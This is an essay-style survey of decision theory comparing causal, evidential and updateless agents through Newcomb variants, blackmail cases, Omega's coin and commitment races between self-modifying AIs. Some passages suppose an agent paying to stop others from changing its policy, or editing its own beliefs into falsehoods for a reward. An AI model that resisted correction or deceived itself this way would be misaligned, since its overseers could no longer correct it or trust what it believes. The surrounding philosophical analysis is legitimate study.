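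Before any message arrives, the policy of paying has an expected loss of 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million, while refusing has an expected loss of 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Becoming an agent that refuses is not yet evidence of a scandal, because the executive's conduct is unrelated to how the AI responds to messages. An EDT agent therefore rewrites itself to refuse, and would pay up to $99.6 million to be able to do so.

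Now suppose the agent never had that chance, and the message arrives. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million, so it prefers to pay. It also sees no reason to rewrite itself to refuse, because the researcher accounted for any rewrite in her forecast, and an agent that will refuse gets the message only if there is a scandal. The agent would even spend almost $50 million to stop someone from making it refuse, provided the researcher had foreseen that too.

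A CDT agent refuses to pay whether it decides before or after reading the message, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, so it has no reason to rewrite itself here. Each theory has a weakness that the other lacks. A CDT agent gives in to Retro Blackmail and can't fix this by rewriting itself. An EDT agent gives in to Evidential Blackmail, but it can fix this if it rewrites itself early enough.

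Soares and Fallenstein call the EDT agent's reasoning flawed because its choice has no effect on the scandal. A defender of EDT could correctly answer that, among agents that read the message, those who pay lose less, but this leaves out the agents that never get a message. Suppose there are a thousand payers and a thousand refusers. The researcher writes to 996 of the payers, who lose $100 million each, and the other four lose $150 million each to scandals. She writes to only four of the refusers, who lose $150 million each, and the other 996 lose nothing. Before the EDT agent knew it had a message, it compared all the payers with all the refusers, but now it compares only the 996 payers and four refusers who got one.

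*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) tells the same story about a house that may have termites. The damage would be $1,000,000 and the demand is $1,000. The paper calls the case XOR Blackmail, after the logical operation that means "exactly one of these is true". In the entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name because the case isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. The letter's sender did not put the termites there and does not threaten to.

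### Self-knowledge and accuracy

Defenders of EDT have a standard reply, the *tickle defence*, to cases where the theory seems to favour an act for what it indicates rather than what it causes. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent might avoid smoking because smokers tend to have the lesion. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent that knows its own desires has already noticed the craving, so smoking gives it no further evidence that it has the lesion.

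It doesn't help here, as both papers point out. An agent that is 99% sure it will pay can be 99% sure that there is no scandal. But it must still conclude that refusing would mean there is a scandal, because the researcher bases her decision on the act itself, not on some desire behind it. So the agent pays, even though it was already almost sure that it would. The only way Yudkowsky and Soares see to stop it is to make it certain in advance that it won't pay, so that it can't evaluate paying at all. Someone would then have to find the right action first and persuade the agent that it was going to take that action.

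The EDT agent pays only if the researcher is very accurate. Suppose her forecast is right with probability *q*, whether or not there is a scandal. If an agent reads the message and refuses, there are two possible explanations for the message. Either there is a scandal and she forecast correctly (weight 0.004*q*), or there is no scandal and she wrongly expected payment (weight 0.996(1 − *q*)). Paying is better only if refusal would raise the probability of a scandal by more than about 67 percentage points, which requires *q* to be above about 99.8%. At 99%, a refuser would put the chance of a scandal at 28%, so the EDT agent would keep its money.

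A smaller demand lets the scheme work with a less accurate predictor. If the termites also have a probability of 0.4%, an EDT agent will pay $1,000 to a predictor who is right only 54% of the time, because paying is worthwhile if it lowers the agent's estimate of the chance of termites by just a tenth of a percentage point. But before any letter arrives, the agent prefers a policy of refusing, however accurate the predictor is, because a policy of paying doesn't change the chance of termites and adds the cost of the payments.

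### A box the agent can see into

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher (2006), involves no demand. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, has put the million in box B if she predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full.

In the original problem, an EDT agent takes only box B. Once it can see the million, its choice is no longer evidence about what the box holds. It then takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, because they contain $1,001,000 and box B alone contains $1,000,000. The predictor expects this and usually leaves box B empty.

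MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) calculate the value of a commitment in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. An agent that always takes both boxes finds box B empty 99% of the time, so it expects 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. If it commits beforehand to leaving box A whenever box B is full, it expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, because it may still take the thousand when box B is empty. The commitment is therefore worth $979,010 before the agent looks, but would cost it $1,000 after it has seen the million.

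It matters that the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to seeing box B full. If she simply forecast the agent's choice and let the agent see the result, an agent that took one box only when box B was empty would prove her wrong every time, so she would not be reliable. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the forecast depend on the agent's policy, which determines its response to a full box.

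Yudkowsky and Soares add that an EDT agent would pay to wear a blindfold. If the predictor forecasts what the blindfolded agent will do, the agent faces the original problem again, where it takes one box and expects $990,000. The blindfold is worth $979,000 to it, $10 less than the commitment, because a blindfolded agent can't tell when to take the thousand from box A. A CDT agent would take both boxes with or without a blindfold, so it has no use for one. The trading AI could protect itself similarly with a mail filter that deleted the researcher's message unread and left no trace. It would then never pay her, and before the message came it would value the filter at $99.6 million, as much as the rewrite.

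### Why the commitment has to come first

An EDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* ranks the available policies by

V*ₜ*(π) = Σ P*ₜ*(*w* | π) · u(*w*),

where P*ₜ*(*w* | π) is the probability it gives to *w* at that time, conditional on its successor having policy π. This is the formula for the CDT agent's successor with ordinary conditional probability in place of the causal kind. By definition, P*ₜ*(*w* | π) is the probability of *w* and π together, divided by the probability of π. If the agent has already ruled *w* out, the numerator is zero for every policy, and no choice of successor can bring *w* back into the sum.

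A commitment is therefore worth making only while the agent thinks it might be in a world where the commitment helps. A commitment to refuse the researcher helps in the worlds where there is no scandal and she doesn't write, and her message rules those worlds out. Seeing a full box also removes the reason to commit, because a commitment to take one box helps by making an empty box unlikely, and the agent now knows that the box isn't empty.

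MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent that compares whole policies, but still conditions on what it has seen, will usually do the same as an agent that compares acts. To behave as it would have committed itself to behave, it has to choose a policy and also leave the observation out of the calculation. An EDT agent that rewrites itself after reading the message chooses a policy but still conditions on the message.

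Information that leaves those worlds open does not do this harm. If the AI learned from a newspaper that there was no scandal, before it knew whether the researcher would write, it would still rewrite itself to refuse, and the rewrite would be worth the full $100 million. To do harm, the information must also be nearly certain. Suppose box B is opaque, a friend looks inside and reports that it is full, and the predictor has forecast how the agent would respond to this report. A two-boxer should find the million only 1% of the time, so even if the friend rarely errs, a mistake is a plausible explanation of the report. If the friend errs with a small probability *e*, a two-boxer should think the box is empty with probability about 99*e*. The EDT agent takes only box B unless *e* is below about one in a hundred thousand.

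The cut-off can also come before the moment of action. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the transparent boxes with Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker who will die in the desert, at a loss equivalent to $1,000,000, unless a driver takes him to the city. She will take him only if she judges that he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and her judgement is right 99% of the time. Someone who will pay expects to lose 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, and someone who won't expects to lose $990,000. The difference is again $979,010, because the two problems have the same structure. An EDT hitchhiker would commit itself to paying while the driver was still deciding, or even after she had decided but before she revealed her decision. Once she opens the car door, it knows that she expects payment. If she can't change her mind on the way, committing itself during the ride has no value to it, even though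 it may not reach a cash machine for another hour.

### What each successor ignores

Suppose the predictor scans the agent at 6:00 and either fills box B or leaves it empty at 6:30. The agent can rewrite itself at 7:00 and will choose between the boxes at 9:00. The boxes are transparent, but the agent has not looked at them before the rewrite. Son-of-CDT will take both boxes whatever it sees, because the rewrite came too late to affect the prediction. An EDT agent treats its choice of successor as evidence of what the predictor found at 6:00, so it writes a successor that will take only box B even if it looks at 8:00 and sees the million. If the agent had looked at 6:45, before the rewrite, its successor would take both.

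Their blind spots are therefore different. A CDT successor disregards any forecast that its rewrite did not cause, however little the agent knew about it. An EDT successor can take account of a forecast made from an old scan, but it gives no weight to possibilities that the agent had already ruled out. (The CDT successor ignores those as well, since it too starts from what the agent knows.)

An EDT successor's blind spot also lasts. Suppose that twenty years later Omega offers it the usual deal on a coin that landed heads the day before the rewrite. The successor refuses to pay if the agent read the result in a newspaper that evening, but pays if the agent never heard how the coin landed, even if it had landed a century earlier. Likewise, if an agent gets to rewrite itself only after reading the researcher's message, its successor will pay her this time and refuse all her later requests,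 provided she makes a separate forecast for each.

Omega's coin toss separates the two theories in the same way. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. The table shows what each kind of agent does on heads if it can rewrite itself only at the stated time. The figures in brackets are the value of a policy of paying minus the value of a policy of refusing, calculated using the agent's own beliefs and method.

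| Time of the rewrite | CDT successor | EDT successor | Agent that keeps to its beliefs from before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan and the toss | Pays (+$45) | Pays (+$45) | Pays (+$45) |
| After the scan, before seeing the coin | Refuses (−$5) | Pays (+$45) | Pays (+$45) |
| After seeing heads | Refuses (−$10) | Refuses (−$10) | Pays (+$45) |

The entries assume that the coin is fair, that the agent can rewrite itself for free, and that Omega is infallible and can predict from an early scan what the agent will turn itself into. They also assume that the agent hasn't seen Omega's prediction, is sure that it is not itself part of that prediction, and expects no other predictor to reward it for refusing.

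Before the scan, CDT and EDT agree, so every agent in the table values a policy of paying at the usual $45 and a policy of refusing at $0.

After the scan, the CDT agent regards the forecast as settled, so it sees a paying policy as only an even chance of losing $10. The EDT agent doesn't hold the forecast fixed. Whichever policy it adopts, it concludes that Omega foresaw that policy. It assigns each policy the same expected value as before the scan, and would do so even if the coin had already landed, provided it hadn't seen the result.

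Once the agent has seen heads, the $100 belongs to a world it has excluded, so both theories produce a refuser.

The agent in the last column still uses the probabilities it had before the toss, so it gives tails a weight of one half even after seeing heads. If it reasons causally, its standard must also date from before the scan, or it would treat the forecast as settled and refuse. An agent could have acquired this standard by rewriting itself before the scan, or could have followed UDT from the start.

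Some of the entries change under different assumptions. Omega may forecast poorly from an old scan if the agent has learned a great deal since, and if its forecasts are right less than 55% of the time, the EDT successor refuses in the middle row too. The successor also refuses there if Omega is slightly fallible and has shown it a forecast of payment. The forecast then has the same role as the full box, and paying would cost $5 on average while giving the agent no further evidence about the forecast. An agent that has seen heads might pay if it suspects that it is a simulation Omega is running after tails. If it gives this a probability of *z* and wants the real agent to have the money, paying is worth 100*z* − 10(1 − *z*) dollars. CDT and EDT would both choose to pay if *z* is above 1/11.

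## An early, limited agent choosing for its more capable successor

An agent that wants to settle its policy before learning how a coin landed only has to avoid looking at the coin. It is harder to avoid learning a fact of arithmetic, because the agent may work it out while searching for the best policy. Suppose Omega replaces its coin with the trillionth binary digit of pi, counting 1 as heads and 0 as tails, and keeps the stakes at $10 and $100. The agent can't compute the digit this year but expects to have enough computing power next year.

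Omega can make its forecast at a time when it can't compute the digit either. It estimates how likely the agent is to pay if the digit turns out to be 1, and if the digit is 0, it hands over the $100 with that probability. The offer then makes sense even though a world where a 0 digit is 1 is contradictory, and it is unclear what the agent would have done there. An agent that rewrites itself before this forecast, and thinks the two digits equally likely, values a policy of paying at the usual $45.

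### One successor under two names

The ideal updateless agent knows every mathematical truth from the start and learns only from its senses, so its later selves only have to look up what the policy prescribes. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, proposed that an agent that also learns by calculating could be updateless by leaving the choice of policy to an early version of itself with a small, fixed computing budget. The early version treats any fact it can't compute within that budget as a future observation and decides how its later self should respond to it.

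A policy for such facts can be a single program that does the harder calculations and then acts on the results, so the early agent is choosing what to run once it has more computing power. It might write a program that pays when Omega asks, but computes and reports the digit if a quiz host offers a prize for it. Next year, the successor finds that the digit is 1. It can prove that the $100 was never available, but it still pays the $10.

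This successor is the early agent's son, because the early agent rewrote itself to become it. It is also the early agent's updateless version, because it follows the policy that looked best before the agent had done the harder calculations. Garrabrant claims that both descriptions apply to the same agent whenever an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. His claim leaves open how the early agent ranks programs. If the early agent follows CDT, the successor is son-of-CDT and ignores every forecast that the rewrite did not cause.

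The identification also doesn't make the successor wise. In the coin game, the early agent understands the simple policy it passes on, but here it gives control to a program whose conclusions it can't foresee. Garrabrant compares this to the problem people face when they must direct an AI more capable than they are.

### When to stop thinking

An ideal agent never gains by waiting to commit, because the policies it can compare already include every plan to wait and learn. A limited agent can compare only a few programs and may misjudge those. If it thinks for another day before committing, it may find a better program, but it may also learn something that makes it unwilling to adopt a policy it would have chosen the day before.

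Suppose the agent must also choose between two trading programs, one of which will earn $100 more than the other. The agent can identify the better one 60% of the time after a quick look and 90% of the time after a day's study, so the study is worth $30. If the study also reveals Omega's digit before the agent has bound itself, the agent loses the $45 that a policy of paying was worth. If this happens with probability *d*, the agent should study first only if 45*d* is less than 30, or *d* is below two-thirds.

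The agent could do better still by committing today only to its response to Omega and choosing a trading program tomorrow. This works when it knows which facts a predictor will use. But an early agent often will not know what situations it will face, or which facts it will be glad to have learned in them.

Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, formalized the choice using a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. The agent first runs the inductor for a small number of steps, *f*(*n*) (for example, log *n*), and uses the resulting rough probabilities to pick a policy. It then runs the inductor for the full *n* steps, and the policy determines how to act on the better probabilities.

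Choosing early helps in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing power than the agent. If the agent uses all its power before choosing, it can simulate the predictor, find out what is in box B, and take both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can foresee this and leaves box B empty. But if the agent picks its policy after only a few steps of computation, the predictor can follow the whole process, and the best policy is to take only box B.

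In the digit game, the agent pays if the digit is too hard to compute in *f*(*n*) steps. If *f* grows more slowly, the agent also pays for easier digits, but it takes longer to arrive at sensible policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off and has no rule for choosing *f*. A reader suggested looking for offers like Omega's at the beginning and settling them at once, but Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognize such offers. Another reader proposed an even earlier stage that would decide how the early stage should choose. Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness about mathematical facts, replied that each extra stage gives more protection against learning too much, but leaves the first decision to an even less informed agent.

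### The race to commit

Wei Dai called Garrabrant's proposal the obvious next step for UDT, and said he had suggested something similar in 2011 under the name UDT2. His 2011 example was a Prisoner's Dilemma between a player with 10¹⁰⁰ computing steps and one with vastly more. While the stronger player works out the consequences of its options, it is likely to simulate the weaker one and discover its move. It then treats that move as a known fact and defects. A weaker player that foresees this will also defect, and both do worse than if they had cooperated.

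Dai objected to the proposal because somebody still has to decide how much computing power the early agent gets. If it gets too little, its probabilities for mathematical facts may be so noisy that it makes a terrible decision. If it gets too much, it may learn facts that ruin its position in *acausal bargaining*, where the parties can't influence each other but each reasons about what the other will do. Once an agent works out that its rival will insist on most of the gains, it can only give in or accept a failed deal, so it would have done better to commit itself before finding this out.

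If several groups are building AIs, each has a reason to give its early agent less time than would otherwise be best. Its AI could then commit before learning about the others' commitments, in the hope that they will work out what it has committed to and adapt. Dai thought this could lead to a harmful arms race and didn't know how to avoid it. Garrabrant planned to leave the amount of computing as an adjustable parameter and prove that the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if the parameter is high enough. He said this would not solve Dai's problem but might show what a solution would achieve.

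An agent that commits early may not have thought of some possibilities. Macé, Clifton and Kollin give an example in *Open-minded updatelessness* based on Chicken, a game in which each player dares or swerves and a crash is the worst result for both. Alice's opponent moves first and can foresee her policy. She loses 1 if she swerves after the opponent dares, 10 if both dare, and nothing if she dares and the opponent swerves. An ordinary opponent will swerve if they foresee that Alice would dare regardless, so she commits to daring and expects to lose nothing.

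The opponent then dares. Alice now thinks for the first time that some opponents might be crazy and dare whatever she would do. If she is *closed-minded*, she keeps to her plan. If she is *open-minded*, she considers what probability *c* she should have given to a crazy opponent at the start, had she thought of it, and follows the policy that was best by that probability. She loses 10*c* on average by always daring and 1 by swerving, so she swerves if *c* is above 10%. She doesn't raise *c* in response to seeing the opponent dare, so she is still updateless about that observation.

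An ordinary opponent can exploit this by deliberately daring, so that she thinks of crazy opponents and swerves. Macé and colleagues accept the risk, because an Alice who thinks *c* should have been one half would expect to lose 5 by refusing to reconsider. They also ask when an open-minded agent would want to close its mind. It might if reconsidering took too much computing, if it feared coming to hold beliefs or preferences that it now rejects, or if others could simulate a closed-minded agent more easily and so took its commitments more seriously. The last reason could restart the race, since agents would gain by being the first to stop thinking.

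In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent need not fear information, because it reacts to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent need not stay ignorant, but said the difficulty is deciding how far an action should depend on a given fact. Making an action depend on a rival's behaviour helps the agent avoid a crash but can also let the rival exploit it, and agents with different early beliefs will decide differently. Yudkowsky's reply works for an agent that has already found its best policy, but a limited agent is still looking for one, and what it learns during the search affects which policy it finds.

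Another participant proposed updating on all calculations while staying updateless about observations. Such an agent would have no reason to avoid thinking, so it would not join the race. It would pay Omega on a coin toss but refuse in the digit game once it had computed a 1. The participant was willing to accept that loss and thought the agent could sometimes avoid it by building a suitable successor in advance. Soto answered that other agents might still gain by committing before doing the calculations, and that the agent would have to choose any precommitment before thinking much about it.

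### The same coin every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) changes Omega's game so that an early commitment keeps costing money. Omega tosses a fair coin once. On heads, it asks the agent for $100 every week. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 each week that it predicts the agent would have paid on heads. (Demski's version swaps heads and tails.) Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 per week. An agent that committed itself based on its beliefs before the toss therefore pays every week if the coin lands heads, and by the hundredth week it has paid $10,000.

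Demski expected many readers to find the payments increasingly foolish as the world where the coin landed tails seemed less and less real. But in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, several readers said they would keep paying. One compared the game to a single offer with a recurring fee. Over 50 years, the agent would pay $260,000 for what had been an even chance of $26 million. The agent also gets all its evidence about the coin in the first week, so it has no more reason to refuse on the hundredth visit than on the first. Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition. The example doesn't show that early binding was a mistake, because the agent that set the policy had already accounted for the weekly payments.

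The game does show how expensive a mistake in the early beliefs can be. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below about 99%. Suppose the agent took the coin to be fair, but with another hour's thought about the evidence it already had, it would have concluded that heads was 99.9% likely. By that better estimate, paying has an expected loss of $89.90 a week (10 − 99.90). Because the agent bound itself before doing that thinking, it will keep paying for as long as Omega comes.

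To limit such mistakes, Demski describes a rule called *Eventual Learning*. The agent chooses its policy using old beliefs, but replaces them with later ones as time passes. Suppose that in week *t* it uses the beliefs it had in week *t*/2. If it learns in week 10 that the coin landed heads, it stops paying in week 20. Demski offers the rule to show what an updateless agent may fail to learn and doesn't insist that a rational agent must follow it. The rule conflicts with the argument from reflective stability, since an agent that foresaw before the toss that it would stop paying would expect to lose $4,950 for every week it refused, and would rewrite itself to keep paying.

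Demski answers that this reasoning assumes the agent trusts its early beliefs. In his example, designers want an AI to reason from human beliefs but can't tell which of two sets of probabilities represents those beliefs. One of the two would lead to catastrophe. The designers would want the AI to find out which set is right and discard the other.

A reader replied that an updateless AI can already do this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. The AI's best policy is to do the calculation and open the right envelope, or to open neither if it has no time. Demski agreed that this works in many cases but gave an example where it fails. An AI thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be what matters, and it will find out which before it acts. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and a world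 full of puppies is worth 90 if puppies do. Making whichever turns out to matter is worth 95 on average, and always making rainbows is worth 50. But suppose that, under each hypothesis, what the AI would make in the world where the other is true also counts. Always making rainbows is now worth 100 on average, while making what matters is still worth 95, so the best policy is to make rainbows whatever the AI finds out.

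The early agent can leave some questions to its successor, but only if it believes the successor should act on the answers. If it doesn't, more computing power later won't help, because the successor will use that power to carry out the original policy.

Demski also sketches a compromise in which the heads and tails branches bargain over how often to pay. In the example, Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. If the agent maximizes the product of its final wealth in the two branches, it pays twice, ending with $300 on heads and $20,500 on tails. Demski admits the idea is rough, since the heads branch gets nothing in return for paying. The result doesn't require a new decision theory. Maximizing the product of the two amounts also maximizes the average of their logarithms, so an ordinary updateless agent that valued money logarithmically would also pay twice.

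### Agents made of heuristics

Soto doubts that real agents will bind themselves to one set of beliefs. He describes them as collections of heuristics that survived selection, and thinks selection is very unlikely to produce an agent that is updateless about everything. He suggests that people are updateless in some situations, as when they insist on punishing a wrong even though it will do no good. But a person's present state of mind doesn't contain an instruction for every future situation. Soto compares this to planning a move in a board game and then discovering that the rules forbid it.

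Soto thinks a better model is a small, slow-learning agent that sets policies for a larger and faster one. If the small agent decides that paying Omega is right, the large one would pay for a long time. But the small agent is also learning and may eventually change its mind. Soto adds that strong updatelessness is a risky bet on one's early beliefs, and that agents that make it may not last. He also grants that agents that keep updating might lose much of what they have to exploiters.

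The best answer to Soto is that the argument starts from an agent that ranks its possible successors by expected utility and can create whichever it prefers. It never predicted that heuristics would combine into an updateless agent. Soto accepts that an agent with this ability is stable only if it is completely updateless, and his slow learner isn't stable in that sense. If it foresees before the toss that it will one day stop paying Omega, and trusts its present beliefs, it expects to gain by making the payments permanent. It can do this without planning its whole future, by rewriting its response to one kind of offer and leaving its other heuristics alone.

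The early agent might still leave itself unbound if it distrusts its present beliefs enough. It would then want its slow part to correct errors in those beliefs without reacting to the fact that the coin landed heads. It can try to separate the two for a coin, but for a digit of pi, the calculation that corrects its beliefs may also reveal the digit. Soto thinks no general rule can separate correcting beliefs from reacting to the digit for an agent that has not already done the thinking.

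## Environments that reward a way of thinking

In nearly all the cases so far, an agent's payoff has depended on what it would do and not on how it decides. In 2010, Yudkowsky described a being that responds to how an agent decides. It shows a parent two boxes, A containing $1,000 and B containing $2,000, and will kill the parent's daughter unless the parent chooses by the rule "take whichever comes first in alphabetical order". The being reads thoughts, so a parent who takes A to save the child fails the test, having still chosen by weighing consequences. A human parent may be unable to comply, but a program could rewrite itself in advance to use the alphabetical rule when it meets these boxes and to weigh consequences the rest of the time. It would then save the child by giving up the extra $1,000 in box B.

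A being could also pay agents for holding certain beliefs. If Omega gives millions to anyone who believes that Paris is in Ohio, an agent that can edit its own beliefs may do well to adopt this one. The false belief might lead it to book some useless flights, but the prize would cover their cost.

Suppose a being will destroy every agent that is using decision theory X at noon. An X agent that learns of this in the morning, and ranks successors by expected utility, will replace itself with an agent that doesn't use X. Such a being is conceivable for any X, so no decision theory that ranks successors by their results, updateless theories included, is stable in every environment. An updateless agent might still keep its policy if the being destroys only programs that calculate a best policy. It could, for example, replace itself with a table that lists the same actions. This wouldn't work with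 the alphabetical being, because its rule also determines which box the agent takes.

A decision rule that ignores results can be stable in any environment. An agent that picked its decision theory alphabetically would keep the alphabetical rule, since, as Yudkowsky remarks, no decision theory comes before "alphabetical". It would keep the rule even if a being was about to destroy everyone who used it. A causal agent that valued causal reasoning above any possible prize would never rewrite itself either. This kind of stability does not count in a rule's favor, and Yudkowsky would think badly of an agent that refused to rewrite itself when its whole species was at stake.

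### The objection from rewarded irrationality

The parent's rewrite is sensible, but that doesn't make the alphabet a good guide to choosing boxes. In general, the fact that an agent would choose to become X does not show that X decides rationally. A defender of CDT can say this about one-boxers and about the agent that pays Omega after the coin lands heads.

The objection is older than the literature on self-modifying programs. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, considered the complaint that causal agents can't be very clever if they come out of Newcomb's problem poor. They answered that a good predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), agreed. He argued that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box when they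 chose. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the choice doesn't cause the reward.

Gibbard and Harper supported their answer with an early form of the transparent version of the problem. They imagined a million subjects, of whom 10,000 found a million dollars in one box. Only 100 of those 10,000 then took the thousand dollars they could see in the other box. The rest said that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of person who would take it. Gibbard and Harper thought it was absurd to leave the thousand. But if the wealth of one-boxers is a good argument for one-boxing, it is an equally good argument for leaving the thousand here, so Gibbard and Harper concluded that something must be wrong with the argument from wealth.

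An evidential agent can resist this. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a character called Erica holds that one person's greater wealth shows that another was irrational only if both faced the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She saw that her box was empty, while her friend Fred saw a million in his, so his wealth doesn't show that she was irrational. When the box is closed, everyone has the same evidence, and the comparison is fair. Supporters of the argument for updatelessness can't use this defence, because any agent that rewrites itself before the prediction will make itself leave the thousand. They have to accept the result that Gibbard and Harper found absurd.

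Lewis asked whether one-boxers must at least admit that a predictor could reward what they consider irrational, and he regretfully concluded that they need not. Suppose the predictor announces that he will now leave the million exactly when he foresees the choice that EDT calls irrational. If that choice were one-boxing, one-boxers would find the million, and EDT would favour one-boxing. If it were two-boxing, two-boxers would leave with $1,001,000, and EDT would favour two-boxing. If EDT were indifferent, neither choice would be irrational, so he would never leave the million, and EDT would favour two-boxing for the extra thousand. Every possibility contradicts itself, so an agent that believes the announcement can't be facing such a predictor. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, in which the two sides can go on disagreeing about whether two-boxers' poverty proves anything.

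His proof covers only predictors who respond to the act. A being could, without contradiction, pay a million to everyone who does not use EDT. An agent still using EDT when that being checks will not get the money, whatever it does next. Evidential agents therefore also need some answer to beings that reward a way of thinking.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky's answer was to limit which problems count. He calls a problem fair if doing worse than others in it reflects badly on an agent's rationality. His proposed test is that the payoffs must depend only on what the agent chooses, or would choose, in that problem, and not on the "ritual of cognition" it uses to choose.

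Newcomb's problem passes this test because the only thing its description mentions about the agent is the agent's choice, first when the predictor fills box B and again when the agent takes the boxes. Someone who took only box B because of the alphabet would get the same million as someone who did so after working out a theory. (Strictly speaking, the original version fails because of its rule about tossing a coin.) The alphabetical being fails because two parents who both take box A can get different outcomes.

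The test concerns the mechanism that produces outcomes, not just the record of past choices and outcomes. Suppose vaccine B makes people ill for a month if they carry a certain gene, but for only a day if they don't. Nearly everyone has chosen vaccine A and been ill for a week, and the few who chose B all happened to carry the gene. The record makes it look as though the choice alone determines the outcome, when the outcome also depends on the gene. A person who knows that she lacks the gene would therefore be foolish to copy the majority.

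In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) defends a similar restriction. The predictor in Newcomb's problem rewards a prediction of one-boxing, which is very different from rewarding irrationality as such. A demon that kills everyone who uses CDT is no evidence against CDT, just as poisoning every patient who receives a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment is useless. But Greene suspects that no decision theory does best in every problem that meets this fairness restriction.

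The agent must also know which problem it faces. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* discusses a predictor who simulates the agent and lets the simulation believe it is in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills box B only if the simulation takes both boxes. The real agent knows about the trick and takes both boxes, so it gets $1,000 if it would one-box in the ordinary problem and $1,001,000 if it would two-box there. If the predictor instead fills the box when the simulation one-boxes, the payoffs are reversed, so no decision theory does best against every such predictor.

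An agent that can rewrite itself beforehand can still deal with these tricksters, because its policy includes what it would do if told that it faces the ordinary problem. If it expects to meet only these two tricksters, it should one-box in that case provided the second is more likely than the first. The payoffs here depend only on the agent's whole policy, as the argument for updatelessness requires. Yudkowsky's test is stricter, because it rules out payoffs that depend on what the agent would do in some other problem.

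### Whether a defender of CDT must accept the line

A causal theorist can agree that the alphabetical being is unfair and argue that Newcomb's problem is unfair too. The predictor responds to a disposition the agent has before it acts, so by the time the agent chooses, that disposition has already had its effect, as a gene would have. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, says that causal theorists will call the standard problem unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

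Yudkowsky himself describes the class of problems that suits CDT, in which payoffs depend only on acts the agent has actually performed. No agent can do better than a causal one on these problems, and the causal agent has no reason to rewrite itself. If payoffs may also depend on what the agent would do, other agents do better and the causal agent wants to change. Each class therefore favours the theory whose supporters propose it as the standard of fairness, and results within either class can't show which standard is right.

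Greene compares the disagreement to a choice of what to vary in an experiment. If one holds the prediction fixed and varies the act, taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more, whether box B is closed or open. If one varies the agent's decision theory before the prediction, the theories that recommend one-boxing yield more. Both results are correct. Greene thinks that decision theories are the right thing to vary, because it is odd to regard an agent's rationality as a handicap. But when the prediction predates the agent's birth, he says, the experiment tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's own rationality. Yudkowsky's test has no such exception, so even people who defend fairness can disagree about which predictors are fair.

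The dispute is also about what counts as the agent's own behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that their functional decision theory, one of the logical decision theories, does at least as well as CDT and EDT in fair problems. They require that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on what the agent does or would do in that problem. Schwarz replies with the case of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he is glad to exist, and he believes that his father followed functional decision theory when facing the same choice. If that theory advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it advises him to have them. An agent who had the same father but followed CDT would remain childless and have a better life.

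One could answer that the causal agent owes his existence to a father who didn't reason as he does. But whether the case is fair depends on whether the father's decision counts as part of the son's behaviour. Functional decision theory links the two decisions, while CDT treats the father's decision as a fact about the past. The example supports Schwarz's conclusion that there is no independent standard of fairness by which functional decision theory always comes out ahead.

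The best reason to count dispositions is that other people constantly try to guess what we will do and treat us accordingly. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver would spend $20 on petrol and food to pick up a hitchhiker and earn a $100 reward. If the driver is selfish, he stops only if he thinks the hitchhiker is more than 20% likely to pay. He has no wish to reward irrationality and needn't care how the hitchhiker thinks. A theory of choice that dismissed such problems as unfair would therefore ignore part of ordinary life.

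Yudkowsky admits that ordinary life doesn't fit his test exactly. Some people blush more easily than others, and some sincerely believe they will pay but then don't. If the driver can judge only sincerity, people who wrongly believe they will pay get a free ride. A hitchhiker who could edit his own beliefs would have a reason to give himself this false belief, much as he would for the being that pays people to be wrong about where Paris is. A shrewd driver would then look for other signs. People may also treat two machines differently, even if both behave the same way, because they think only one is conscious. The practical argument therefore shows that dispositions matter, but not that ways of thinking never do.

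### What remains without the restriction

Even someone who accepts Yudkowsky's line can't use it to show that a particular way of deciding is rational. If payoffs don't depend on how an agent thinks, an agent that rewrites itself has no reason to prefer one way of thinking to another that leads to the same policy. Schwarz points out that a CDT agent will refuse blackmail if it is given enough pride that it would rather suffer than pay. A causal agent that cares as much about its copy's payoff as about its own will also cooperate with that copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish causal agent could therefore get the policy it wants by building a causal successor with different values.

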